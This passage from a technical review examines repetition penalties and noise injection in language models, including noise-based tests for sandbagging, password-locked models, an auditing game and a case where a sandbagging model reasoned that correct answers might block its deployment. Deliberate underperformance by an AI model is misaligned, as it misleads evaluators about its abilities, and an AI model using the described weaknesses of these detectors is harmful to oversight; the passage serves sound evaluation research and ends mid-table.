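But much useful text has to repeat itself. A computer program, for example, needs the same brackets, commas and quotation marks again and again. If the right token has appeared before and has a positive logit *z*, and a new token's logit is lower by *g*, the penalty makes greedy decoding choose the wrong token whenever *g* < *z*(1 − 1/θ). With *z* = 20 and θ = 1.3, that happens at any gap below 4.6, so the model can assign a bracket a probability of almost 99% and still write something else.

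Hollows measured the damage with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had to write data in JSON, a strict format full of brackets and quotation marks. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1, and 23% at θ = 1.3. The penalty's effect also depends on how high a model's logits are, even though adding the same number to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged. When Hollows shifted all logits up by 5 in one run and down by 5 in another, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed at θ = 1.3, depending on the model. A setting that works for one model may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

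Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem by subtracting from the token's logit. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often the token has appeared, so it eventually becomes too small as the loop grows more probable. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, with a presence penalty of 1, top-p sampling still could not leave the loop in 77% to 100% of repeated passages. A frequency penalty grows with each occurrence. When it counted occurrences across the whole text, it eventually made it possible to leave the loop in every passage, but it also penalized words that a long answer needs.

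DRY is more selective, since it acts only on tokens that would continue a repeated passage. With its default settings, a token that would extend a match of *m* tokens loses

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,m-2}$$

from its logit if *m* is at least 2. A match of five tokens costs 4.3, and a match of ten costs about 70, which rules the token out in practice.

### Random changes to the logits as a control

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with other remedies on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Weidmann invented DRY, so the comparison is not independent, but it includes a control directly relevant to noise. The control changed the logits as often as DRY did, but without looking for repeated text. If any disturbance of the logits were enough to stop repetition, the control should have worked about as well as DRY.

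The table gives the share of steps at which the new token extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text:

| Method | Steps that extended a match |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.4% |
| Control without matching | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated sequences | 4.3% |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.5% |

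The control was statistically indistinguishable from doing nothing. Even on prompts where the researchers had planted loops, it made almost no difference, while DRY cut repetition roughly in half. Contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that a smaller model also favours, slightly increased repetition.

This counts against the idea that a little untargeted logit noise is enough, but it does not contradict the results on temperature. DRY leaves most tokens unchanged at most steps, so a control that intervenes equally often is also a limited disturbance, while raising the temperature changes the probabilities at every step. The measure also includes short, harmless repetitions, which there is no particular reason to expect noise to remove. The control altered only the logits, so it did not test noise in the weights.

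### What the penalties cost

Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY did not lower the scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on conversation, general knowledge or grade-school maths. Banning repeated sequences outright, in contrast, cost more than ten percentage points on both the knowledge and the maths tests. Chen and Wang found that DRY was much less harmless with smaller models:

| Model and test | Default settings | With DRY |
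|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |

Mathematical reasoning constantly reuses expressions, and DRY discourages this. In one case with DRY, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) but gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its answer. The model solved 85 MATH-500 problems only without DRY. With DRY, it reached the token limit on 58 of them, so a remedy for loops can also leave answers unfinished.

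The two studies differ in model size, problem difficulty and how far back DRY looks for matches. Weidmann and colleagues limited the search to 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang used the same limit, Qwen3-4B recovered some of its accuracy on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 percentage points below the default, so the search range explains only part of the difference in results.

Chen and Wang's own remedy counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. It subtracts a penalty starting at the second earlier occurrence and triples it with each further one. After five occurrences the penalty is 21.6, higher than the median log-odds that any of their models reached after 200 repetitions. When they used this count instead of DRY's match length, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the default on all four tests.

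The growing penalty gives this method an advantage over noise of a fixed strength, which has no more force after a hundred copies than after one. Chen and Wang's results for structured text show the difference. Each model wrote 360 responses per setting, and "items" is the average share of the requested items that it produced:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B: loops to the limit | Qwen3-4B: items | Llama-3.1-8B: loops to the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: items |
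|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59 | 34% | 54 | 66% |
| Plain sampling, *T* = 1 | 24 | 40% | 0 | 47% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 22 | 53% | 4 | 63% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.1 | 6 | 40% | 7 | 43% |
| DRY | 31 | 41% | 32 | 72% |
| Count only | 0 | 36% | 0 | 67% |
| DRY and count | 0 | 38% | 0 | 73% |

No setting was best for both models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count eliminated the loops that ran to the limit and, unlike plain sampling, did not reduce the number of items. Qwen3-4B produced the most items with a mild repetition penalty, although 22 of its responses still looped to the end.

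Penalties target repeated tokens, so they can miss a model that keeps making the same argument in new words. Duan and colleagues note that the usual methods against word-for-word repetition do not catch this kind of circular reasoning. Random sampling has an advantage here because it can change the model's course without detecting a loop. Penalties also cause problems when the user wants repetition. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, models had to copy a given text several times, and the DRY penalty reduced their success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

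Other methods avoid loops without random choices. Chen and Wang mention local temperature beam search, a 2023 method by Lee and colleagues that adjusts the probabilities during beam search by a fixed rule. Like greedy decoding, it gives the same response every time if the computation is reproducible.

### Training the model not to loop

Penalties and sampling don't change the model, but developers can also train it to repeat itself less. In unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019, the model learns to give unwanted continuations, such as repetitions, a lower probability. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repeated sentences so that each further copy would become less likely instead of more likely. This works against self-reinforcement, whereas sampling only gives the model a chance to escape it.

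These methods were developed when loops were mostly repeated sentences in ordinary prose. Instruction-following models later looped less often as they grew larger and their training data improved, but the problem returned with reasoning models.

To address the learning errors directly, Pipis and colleagues suggest finding places in a teacher model's text that are hard for the student model to predict and adding short hints there. They have not yet tested this on real models.

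Pipis and colleagues also found that a good reasoning model did not need randomness, at least in their graph task. The model trained on walks that favoured untried paths performed perfectly under greedy decoding, and when they raised the temperature, it began returning to some paths that had already failed.

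## How often does noise raise an honest model's benchmark score?

When experimenters make hundreds of noised copies of an honest model, at least one copy usually scores a little higher than the original. Luck can account for most of these gains, because the experimenters keep only the best score. In an experiment that used a single noise setting, accuracy hardly changed. Larger gains are possible when something other than sandbagging lowers a model's score, and an evaluator can easily mistake them for signs of sandbagging.

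### The honest models in the sandbagging experiment

The largest set of results comes from Tice and colleagues, who published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They tested most models with two prompts, one asking for accurate answers and one asking for bad ones. Two other models were password-locked, so their honest condition was the one with the password.

A standard test consists of five sweeps through the noise strengths, and the improvement ratio compares the best score with the one without noise.

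Four of the benchmarks need only a short answer. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) contains grade-school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. The fifth is GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning. For MMLU and ARC, Tice and colleagues used small subsets of 100 questions each. These are the improvement ratios of the honest models, with the range for the same models when they were sandbagging:

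| Model | ARC | WMDP | MMLU | GSM8K | BoolQ | When sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.030 | 1.074 | 1.055 | 1.143 | 1.05 | 1.18 to 1.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.067 | 1.045 | 1.055 | 1.000 | | 1.52 to 2.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.010 | 1.049 | 1.000 | | | 1.27 to 1.76 |
| Phi-3-small | 1.020 | 1.034 | 1.045 | | | 1.20 to 1.54 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.028 | 1.049 | 1.042 | | | 2.25 to 10.29 |
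| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.000 | 1.047 | 1.026 | | | 1.56 to 2.74 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, with password | | | | 1.000 | | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, with password | | 1.01 | | | | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | | | | 1.075 | | 1.52 |

In 20 of the 24 honest cases, at least one noised copy scored higher than the original. The honest ratios average 1.04, and only one, at 1.14, is above 1.08. The lowest sandbagging ratio is 1.18, which is higher than every honest ratio but close to the highest.

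The ratio exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it depends on the score without noise. A gain of three percentage points gives a ratio of 1.10 if the model starts at 30%, but only 1.03 if it starts at 90%. Since no score can exceed 100%, an honest model that starts at 95% cannot get a ratio above about 1.05. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% when it was sandbagging on ARC to reach a ratio of 10.29.

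Only the four GSM8K results come from tests where a loop was possible. They include the two highest ratios for honest models, but the other two are exactly 1.000.

Both high ratios rest on little data. Llama-3-8B's 1.143 is an average of five measurements with a standard error of 0.080, so it is less than two standard errors above 1. Mistral Large answered only 30 problems, and its ratio of 1.075 corresponds to an increase from 28 correct answers to 30. Noise may have ended a loop in some of these responses, but Tice and colleagues did not count loops.

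### The best of many runs

The improvement ratio cannot fall below 1, because it uses the highest score in a sweep that includes the original model at σ = 0. If every noised copy does worse, the ratio is exactly 1. An average of 1.04 therefore does not mean that noise raised scores by 4% on average, since the ratio leaves out the copies that lost accuracy.

Choosing the maximum also favours lucky copies. Suppose a model has a true score of *p*, meaning that it answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and the benchmark has *n* questions. If *N* runs are independent of each other, the best score among them is on average about

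$$p + c_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the square root is the standard deviation of a single run's score, and $c_N$ depends only on the number of runs. It is about 1.16 for 5 runs, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500.

With 100 questions and a true score of 80%, the standard deviation is four percentage points. The formula puts the best of 100 runs at about 90%, and an exact calculation gives 89.4%. The ratio is then about 1.12, although no run was any better than the others. More questions reduce this inflation, and more runs increase it:

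| Questions | Best of 5 runs | Best of 100 runs | Best of 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 350 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but noised copies of a model are not, because most of them get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. Suppose that of 100 questions, every copy gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and each copy has an even chance on the other 20. The average score is still 80%, but the best of 100 copies reaches only about 85.5%, or 1.07 times the average. Strong noise also reduces the number of copies that could realistically get the top score, because it damages many of them badly.

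Most of the honest models' ratios in the table are between 1.00 and 1.07, which is about what luck could produce with correlated copies. This does not prove that all the gains were luck. An experimenter could check by testing the winning copy on new questions. A copy that had really improved would keep at least part of its lead instead of falling back to the original model's score.

Luck cannot explain the sandbagging models' large ratios. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues fixed the noise at the strength that had worked best and drew 100 new sets of random numbers. The sandbagging models' best score kept rising with more draws, and the gains shrank once it approached the honest score. The best of 100 draws is always at least as good as the best of the first 50, so the evidence against luck is how far the score rose.

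An informal replication tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 GSM8K questions. It used ten sets of noise at five strengths each, which gave 50 noised copies instead of about 500 and made it less likely that one would score higher by chance. Some sets of noise raised the score when the prompt asked the model to do badly, but the write-up describes no such gain under the ordinary prompt.

In this replication, the model most often underperformed by guessing an answer without any reasoning. Under the ordinary prompt, it rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise strength, so there was no such habit for the noise to disrupt.

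### Noise without selection

Measuring the average effect of noise requires choosing the setting in advance and reporting the result whether it is good or bad. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They wanted to detect wrong answers rather than improve accuracy, but they also checked whether the noise made the model less accurate.

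The experiment tested Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set. For each response, the program drew one list of small, positive random numbers and added it at every token to the activations of layers 20 to 32, in the part of each layer that follows the attention step. This has the same effect as changing some of the model's parameters for the length of that response. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.5, and the most frequent answer counted.

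The model solved 23.64% of the questions without noise and 24.09% with it, a difference of about six questions. On a benchmark of this size, a score of 24% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues claim only that the noise did not reduce accuracy.

The noise made answers vary more when the model was wrong than when it was right, which made wrong answers easier to detect. Accuracy hardly rose, presumably because when the noise changed a wrong answer, the new one was usually wrong too. The experiment provides little evidence about loops because the accuracy figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, where fewer responses would loop than under greedy decoding.

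### Rounding errors as natural noise

Greedy decoding already contains unintentional noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, is especially coarse. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the sum rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds them one at a time, each result rounds back to 1.

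The order of additions depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), how many GPUs share the work, and how many prompts they process at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied all three in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran each of four models on the same prompts, under greedy decoding, in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32 prompts).

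The table shows how much results differed between configurations. The first three columns give the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. The last gives the standard deviation of response length in tokens, averaged over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | Length on AIME 2024, BF16 |
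|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their responses on AIME varied far more than those of the other two. A spread of 9.2 points is about what a model would show if it had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems in every configuration. The spread is large partly because the benchmark is small, with each problem worth 3.3 points. Accuracy varied much less on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

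Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, rounding changed these to 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have". With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the responses to every AIME problem differed between configurations, diverging after 46 tokens on average. Many such changes are harmless, but in a long chain of thought, one of them can lead to a different method and a different answer.

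Rounding therefore acts much like very weak weight noise, and it suits this question better because nobody selects the best result. But Yuan and colleagues measured how much the scores varied, not whether rounding raises or lowers them on average. Their results show that small disturbances can change an honest reasoning model's score considerably in either direction.

Some of the variation in length could come from loops that occur in one configuration but not another. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often looped on AIME problems when Pipis and colleagues tested it. Yuan and colleagues let it write up to 32,768 tokens but did not count loops, so this is a guess.

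Selecting the best configuration would make this variation look like a gain. The best of 12 runs is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above their mean, which for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is 15 points. If the average score were 50%, the best run would score 1.3 times the average without any added noise. That ratio is higher than any Tice and colleagues found for honest models, and higher than some they found for sandbagging models.

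An evaluator can avoid this problem by controlling the arithmetic before adding noise. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy decoding, or their own method, which stores the parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes two later remedies. One gives the same result for every batch size on one type of GPU, but makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. The other, ReproFuse, also gives identical results across different types of GPU.

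### Gains in models that were not sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues provide the clearest sign that noise can raise a score for reasons other than hidden ability. In their auditing game, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the red team trained two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so on a set of hacking exercises and was supposed to perform normally elsewhere.

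After the game, the researchers tested both models with and without the password. They added noise to LoRA adapters at increasing strengths, using several sets of random numbers. They calculated the improvement ratio, but used an average of several runs as the score without noise.

The averaging makes an unlucky baseline less of a problem, but the score with noise is still the best of many runs.

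The average ratio was 1.094 (±0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (±0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The second figure is almost the same as the 1.04 average for the honest models of Tice and colleagues. The difference of 0.056 between the two groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but it was smaller than the variation within each group, so a single ratio of 1.07 could easily come from either.

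The noise worked much better when Taylor and colleagues tried it on models prompted to underperform, with ratios of around 2. This agrees with the results of Tice and colleagues and suggests that noise disrupts an instruction in the prompt more easily than a habit from training. The two password-locked models in the earlier study are an exception, with ratios of 3.12 and 5.00. Taylor and colleagues also trained Cedar to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, which may have made its underperformance harder to disrupt.

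With the password in the prompt, Cedar and Oak were not hiding anything, but noise still often raised their scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Oak scored 80% both with and without the password, while the original model, before the red team's training, scored 88%. Because the password did not recover the missing eight points, Oak probably lost them as a side effect of the training rather than by underperforming deliberately. Noise raised Oak's score on this benchmark considerably, even though the red team had not intended Oak to sandbag there.

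To see whether this was a general pattern, Taylor and colleagues compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama model on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.74), and the relationship was about equally steep with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects under-elicitation, whatever its cause.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are calculated. A low score without noise increases both the ratio, because it is the denominator, and the distance from the original model. Errors in this baseline score would therefore move both quantities in the same direction even if neither carried any information about the noise. The similar relationship with and without the password is stronger evidence, because it shows that the ratio does not depend much on whether the model is hiding its ability.

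Noise could raise an honest model's score by breaking repetition loops. Some of the tasks in Taylor and colleagues' noise experiment required written reasoning, and others required long sequences of actions, such as playing tic-tac-toe or doing hacking exercises, in which a model can repeat the same failed action many times. Taylor and colleagues do not mention repetition in either appendix on the experiment, so their results do not show how much of the gain, if any, came from breaking loops.

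### When an innocent cause looks like hiding

Repetition did raise suspicion in another part of the auditing game. The red team's models included Yew, an honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team, whose task was to find the sandbagging models, knew Yew's size but not its origin, and expected it to be more capable than it was. When Yew repeated commands and strategies that had already failed, the blue team suspected that this real limitation was deliberate.

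Other methods led to similar mistakes. Some prompts unrelated to the task raised honest models' scores. Training on a single correct demonstration raised the score of Baobab, another honest model, by ten percentage points on difficult science questions, and the blue team took this increase as a sign that Baobab was sandbagging. In the first phase of the final game, the team flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones.

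Noise causes the same problem if an evaluator treats any substantial gain as proof of sandbagging. Tice and colleagues argue that sandbagging models' gains are distinctive enough that evaluators don't need to compare them with an honest version. This seems reasonable for ratios above 2 in the models they tested, because none of their honest models came close. It is less convincing for ratios between 1.1 and 1.3, which can result from luck on a small benchmark, rounding or innocent under-elicitation.

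Tice and colleagues trained a classifier on some models and tested it on others, using only the improvement ratio. It classified 96% of cases correctly, but was less accurate for Llama-3-8B, at 90%. They think this was likely due to false positives on GSM8K, where the sample was small.

A single sweep was also least reliable on GSM8K, where a sandbagging model beat the highest honest ratio in 58% of sweeps, compared with 96% on ARC. Sandbagging was therefore hardest to recognise in the tests where loops can occur.

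If sandbagging were rare, many of the models flagged by a classifier with 96% accuracy would be honest. Half of the cases in the study were sandbagging. Suppose only 50 out of 1,000 models sandbag, and the classifier is right about 96% of the sandbagging models and 96% of the honest ones. It would flag 48 sandbagging models and 38 honest ones, so 44% of the flagged models would be honest.

The share would be higher if honest models in real audits loop more often than the ones in the study. This is plausible for reasoning models, which often loop under greedy decoding. Tice and colleagues did not include any reasoning models in their experiment.

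An evaluator can learn more by reading the responses from before and after the noise was added. Tice and colleagues found that Mistral Large, when sandbagging, sometimes reasoned that a correct answer might prevent its deployment. Such remarks were absent from the responses of the two noised copies that solved every problem. If the original responses had instead repeated a sentence until the token limit, and the noised copy had finished them, the more likely explanation would be that the noise broke a repetition loop.

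This check does not always work, because a model can underperform without any explanation in its output. Cedar was one such case, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its responses.

The test also requires access to the model's parameters, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out in its overview of five approaches to detecting sandbagging. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model cannot add noise to its weights.

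Taylor and colleagues suggest that evaluators focus on getting the best performance out of a model before trying to explain why it underperformed. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both Cedar and Oak on the tasks where they had been sandbagging. It also raised the scores of some honest models. Those gains are false alarms when an evaluator is trying to detect sandbagging, but they help in measuring what the model can do.

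## Why do selected random perturbations improve scores so much?

Selected random perturbations improve scores mainly because many perturbed copies of the model vote on each answer. A single noised copy of an honest model, even the best of thousands, usually gains little on new problems, while fifty copies voting often gain ten points or more. Selection helps by removing unreliable copies and favouring those that give their answers in the expected form. Some copies also seem to be better at the task itself, but this is much less common than the largest gains suggest.

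### How common improvements are near the original weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often random weight noise makes a model better at a task. They call this the solution density. If *s*(θ) is the score of a model with parameters θ, the density for a gain of at least *m* is

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

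with a noise strength σ of 0.005. When *m* is zero, the density is the share of noised copies that score at least as well as the original.

Gan and Isola made 500 noised copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models and measured the share of copies that scored higher than the original. From the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to the largest, with 32 billion, this share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share with larger gains, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size.

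If noise corrected as many wrong answers as it spoiled right ones, about half of the copies would score at least as well as the original, so a share of 60% is only modestly above that level. The share also depends on whether the original happened to score high or low, because Gan and Isola compare every copy with the same baseline score. The clearer finding is that noise of this strength nearly always harms a small model but often leaves a large one as good as before.

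They also argue that the better copies are specialists. They scored 500 copies on seven tasks, ranked them on each task, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result rose with model size, so in larger models a copy's rank on one task was a weaker predictor of its rank on another. However, rankings that depended only on luck would also be uncorrelated, and this measure would count them as complete specialisation.

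A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that noise could help by switching a network between kinds of behaviour it has already learned. They trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve, using a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other shapes. Its noised copies continued the same opening in many different ways, and some continued a straight line better than the original did. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it. Small noise had almost no effect on an untrained network.

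### How RandOpt works

RandOpt is Gan and Isola's method for using these copies. It draws *N* random seeds, each of which determines one full set of noise, and assigns each seed a noise strength of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. For each seed, it adds the noise to the original parameters and scores the resulting copy on 200 training problems. It then keeps the *K* best copies. Each of these answers every new problem greedily, and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

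In the main experiments, *N* is 5,000 and *K* is 50. The scores before and after RandOpt, in per cent, include those on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1 → 8.4 | 39.9 → 54.1 | 19.8 → 35.3 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 6.7 → 52.7 | 58.8 → 76.4 | 43.2 → 59.7 | 13.4 → 30.4 |
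| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 → 58.4 | 79.8 → 87.1 | 58.6 → 68.7 | 24.5 → 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 → 63.6 | 79.8 → 86.7 | 47.0 → 59.5 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 64.8 → 85.0 | 82.9 → 89.5 | 60.6 → 73.7 | 28.7 → 35.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B (base) | 9.8 → 30.2 | 78.5 → 85.0 | 31.3 → 59.3 | 13.9 → 28.9 |

With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, but the models trained with those methods answered each question only once. RandOpt did not help GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and its gains levelled off for large models and large *N*. Gan and Isola therefore leave open how far it can take a model beyond its original abilities.

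### One copy or fifty

Comparing the vote with the best copy's answers alone (*K* = 1) shows the effect of voting. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports both for five models on five tasks. Averaged over the 25 combinations, a vote among fifty copies gained 14.4 percentage points over the original model, while the best copy alone gained 1.6. With Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, the original scored 10.8%, the best copy 10.7%, and the vote 63.6%.

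The gain from a single copy also differs a lot between studies. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report 0.3 points. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) report an average of 4.6 points for the best of 1,000 copies in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, and they quote a single-copy score from Gan and Isola that amounts to a gain of 9.1 points.

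A vote among several copies of a model can be much more accurate than a single copy. Suppose each copy gets a problem right 65% of the time and all the wrong copies give the same answer. A vote of fifty copies is then right about 98% of the time. If each copy is right only 35% of the time, the vote is almost never right. In practice, wrong answers often differ, so the right answer can win even when most copies are wrong.

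Dufour and colleagues give a general lower bound for copies drawn without selection. If there are *A* possible answers and the most frequent one leads the next by γ, a vote of *K* copies returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

$$1 - (A - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

For the example with 65% and 35%, the lead is 0.3 and the bound is 89%. The argument holds even if no copy is better than the original model, as long as the right answer is the most frequent one on enough problems that the original gets wrong.

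Tice and colleagues' test for sandbagging scores one noised copy at a time, so the single-copy results are the right comparison. Zhang and colleagues reported small gains in most combinations, with exceptions on OlympiadBench. The best copy raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 28.7% to 37.5% and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's from 13.4% to 19.9%. These improvement ratios, 1.31 and 1.49, are both above 1.18, the lowest ratio Tice and colleagues found for a sandbagging model. The copies were selected on different problems from those in the final test, so the gains don't come from picking the luckiest test score. A model that isn't sandbagging can therefore produce a ratio that looks suspicious, at least after a search through many copies.

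### Why sandbagging is an unlikely cause

Gan and Isola reject the explanation that the noise raised scores by disrupting sandbagging in their models. Their main evidence is the OLMo-3-7B base model in the last row of the table. Its developers published the training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform. RandOpt still raised its score by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 28 points on MATH-500.

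This is strong evidence that large gains can occur without deliberate sandbagging, but it does not show that the original scores reflected everything the model could do. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may know how to solve a problem and still answer in the wrong form. On several tasks, fifty voting copies of the base model did about as well as a single greedy response from the instruction-tuned version, scoring 59.3% against 60.6% on MATH-500 and 28.9% against 28.7% on OlympiadBench. On ROCStories, where the model has to put five sentences in order and output only letters, the base model's score rose from 24.1% to 64.5%, and the instruction-tuned version scored 64.0%. RandOpt may have made up for some of the missing instruction training.

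Gan and Isola give two further arguments. One is that sandbagging is usually considered a problem of larger models, but RandOpt also helps Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They cite an increase from 39.9% to 61.2% on GSM8K, but their own results list 61.2% as another method's score. RandOpt reached 54.1%, and the argument still holds with that number.

The other argument compares RandOpt with majority voting over ordinary samples from the original model. Gan and Isola reason that if the model knew the answers but occasionally gave wrong ones on purpose, voting should recover its ability, yet RandOpt did better on most benchmarks. This is their weakest argument, because a model that sandbags consistently would give the wrong answer in most samples, and voting would not expose it. Their comparison with voting has also not held up well.

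### Better answers or better formatting?

Gan and Isola tested whether the copies solved more problems or only wrote their answers in a form the grading program accepted. They ran RandOpt on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 3,000 copies and a vote among fifty of them, then compared the resulting answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with the original model's. A strict checker accepted an answer only in the required format, for example after a particular marker.

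The final score was 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, the original had already found the right number but presented it wrongly, so the gain there was only in format. The vote corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3% and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 0.7%.

These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% with the strict checker, but it scored 79.8% on GSM8K in the main results. A more lenient checker probably explains most of this difference. If so, much of the 31-point gain disappears when the checker is less strict, since RandOpt gains only 7.3 points in the main results.

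Gan and Isola call the 12.3% a "reasoning thicket", but the category is broader than its name. It comes from comparing one greedy response with a vote of fifty, so it includes problems that voting alone would have solved. It may also include responses that the token limit cut off before the model gave an answer. Gan and Isola describe a thicket as a mixture of things that help on a benchmark, including format, skill and knowledge. They found that format also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain, so the problem is not specific to random noise.

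### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour and colleagues ran Gan and Isola's code and obtained similar gains, but they dispute that the gains depend on experts hidden in the surrounding weights. They call the general procedure perturb-select-vote, and they kept the selection and voting steps fixed while they changed what the noise affected.

They began by adding noise to a single decoder block, one of the model's layers. On Countdown, the original OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6%, and adding noise to all its weights raised this to 90.8%. Noise in any one block produced much of the same improvement. Even noise in a single component of the first block, such as the weights that produce the attention values, gave at least 85% of the gain.

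Next they left the weights alone and used logit noise, drawn once for each "copy" and kept for every problem. These are the results on MATH-500 with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Copies tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy | | 63.3% |
| Weight noise, 50 voting | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Weight noise, 50 voting | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Logit noise, 50 voting | 1,000 | 81.3% |
| Ordinary sampling at *T* = 0.7, majority vote | | 77.7% |

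The test set had 300 problems, so the best result is only two problems ahead of weight noise with 5,000 copies. In a larger and more informative comparison, Dufour and colleagues used the original prompts and scoring, with 5,000 copies for each kind of noise. They found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three cases, all on arithmetic tasks, and worse in three, on story ordering and classifying chemical reactions.

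In nine of twelve model-task pairs, combining weight noise and logit noise helped no more than the better of the two alone. The combination might have helped more if the two acted in different ways, so this result fits the earlier finding that small weight noise acts mostly as a shift in the logits.

Logit noise leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot create a copy with better internal processing. Since it produces about the same gains as weight noise on most tasks, those gains do not require experts in weight space. Dufour and colleagues say that such experts might still exist. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models might benefit from weight noise in ways that logit noise cannot reproduce.

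### Ordinary sampling and voting

The two studies report similar results for weight noise but very different results for its most important control, majority voting over ordinary samples. These are their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct under the original protocol, in per cent. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Task | Sampling and voting, Gan and Isola | Sampling and voting, Dufour and colleagues | Weight noise, Gan and Isola | Weight noise, Dufour and colleagues |
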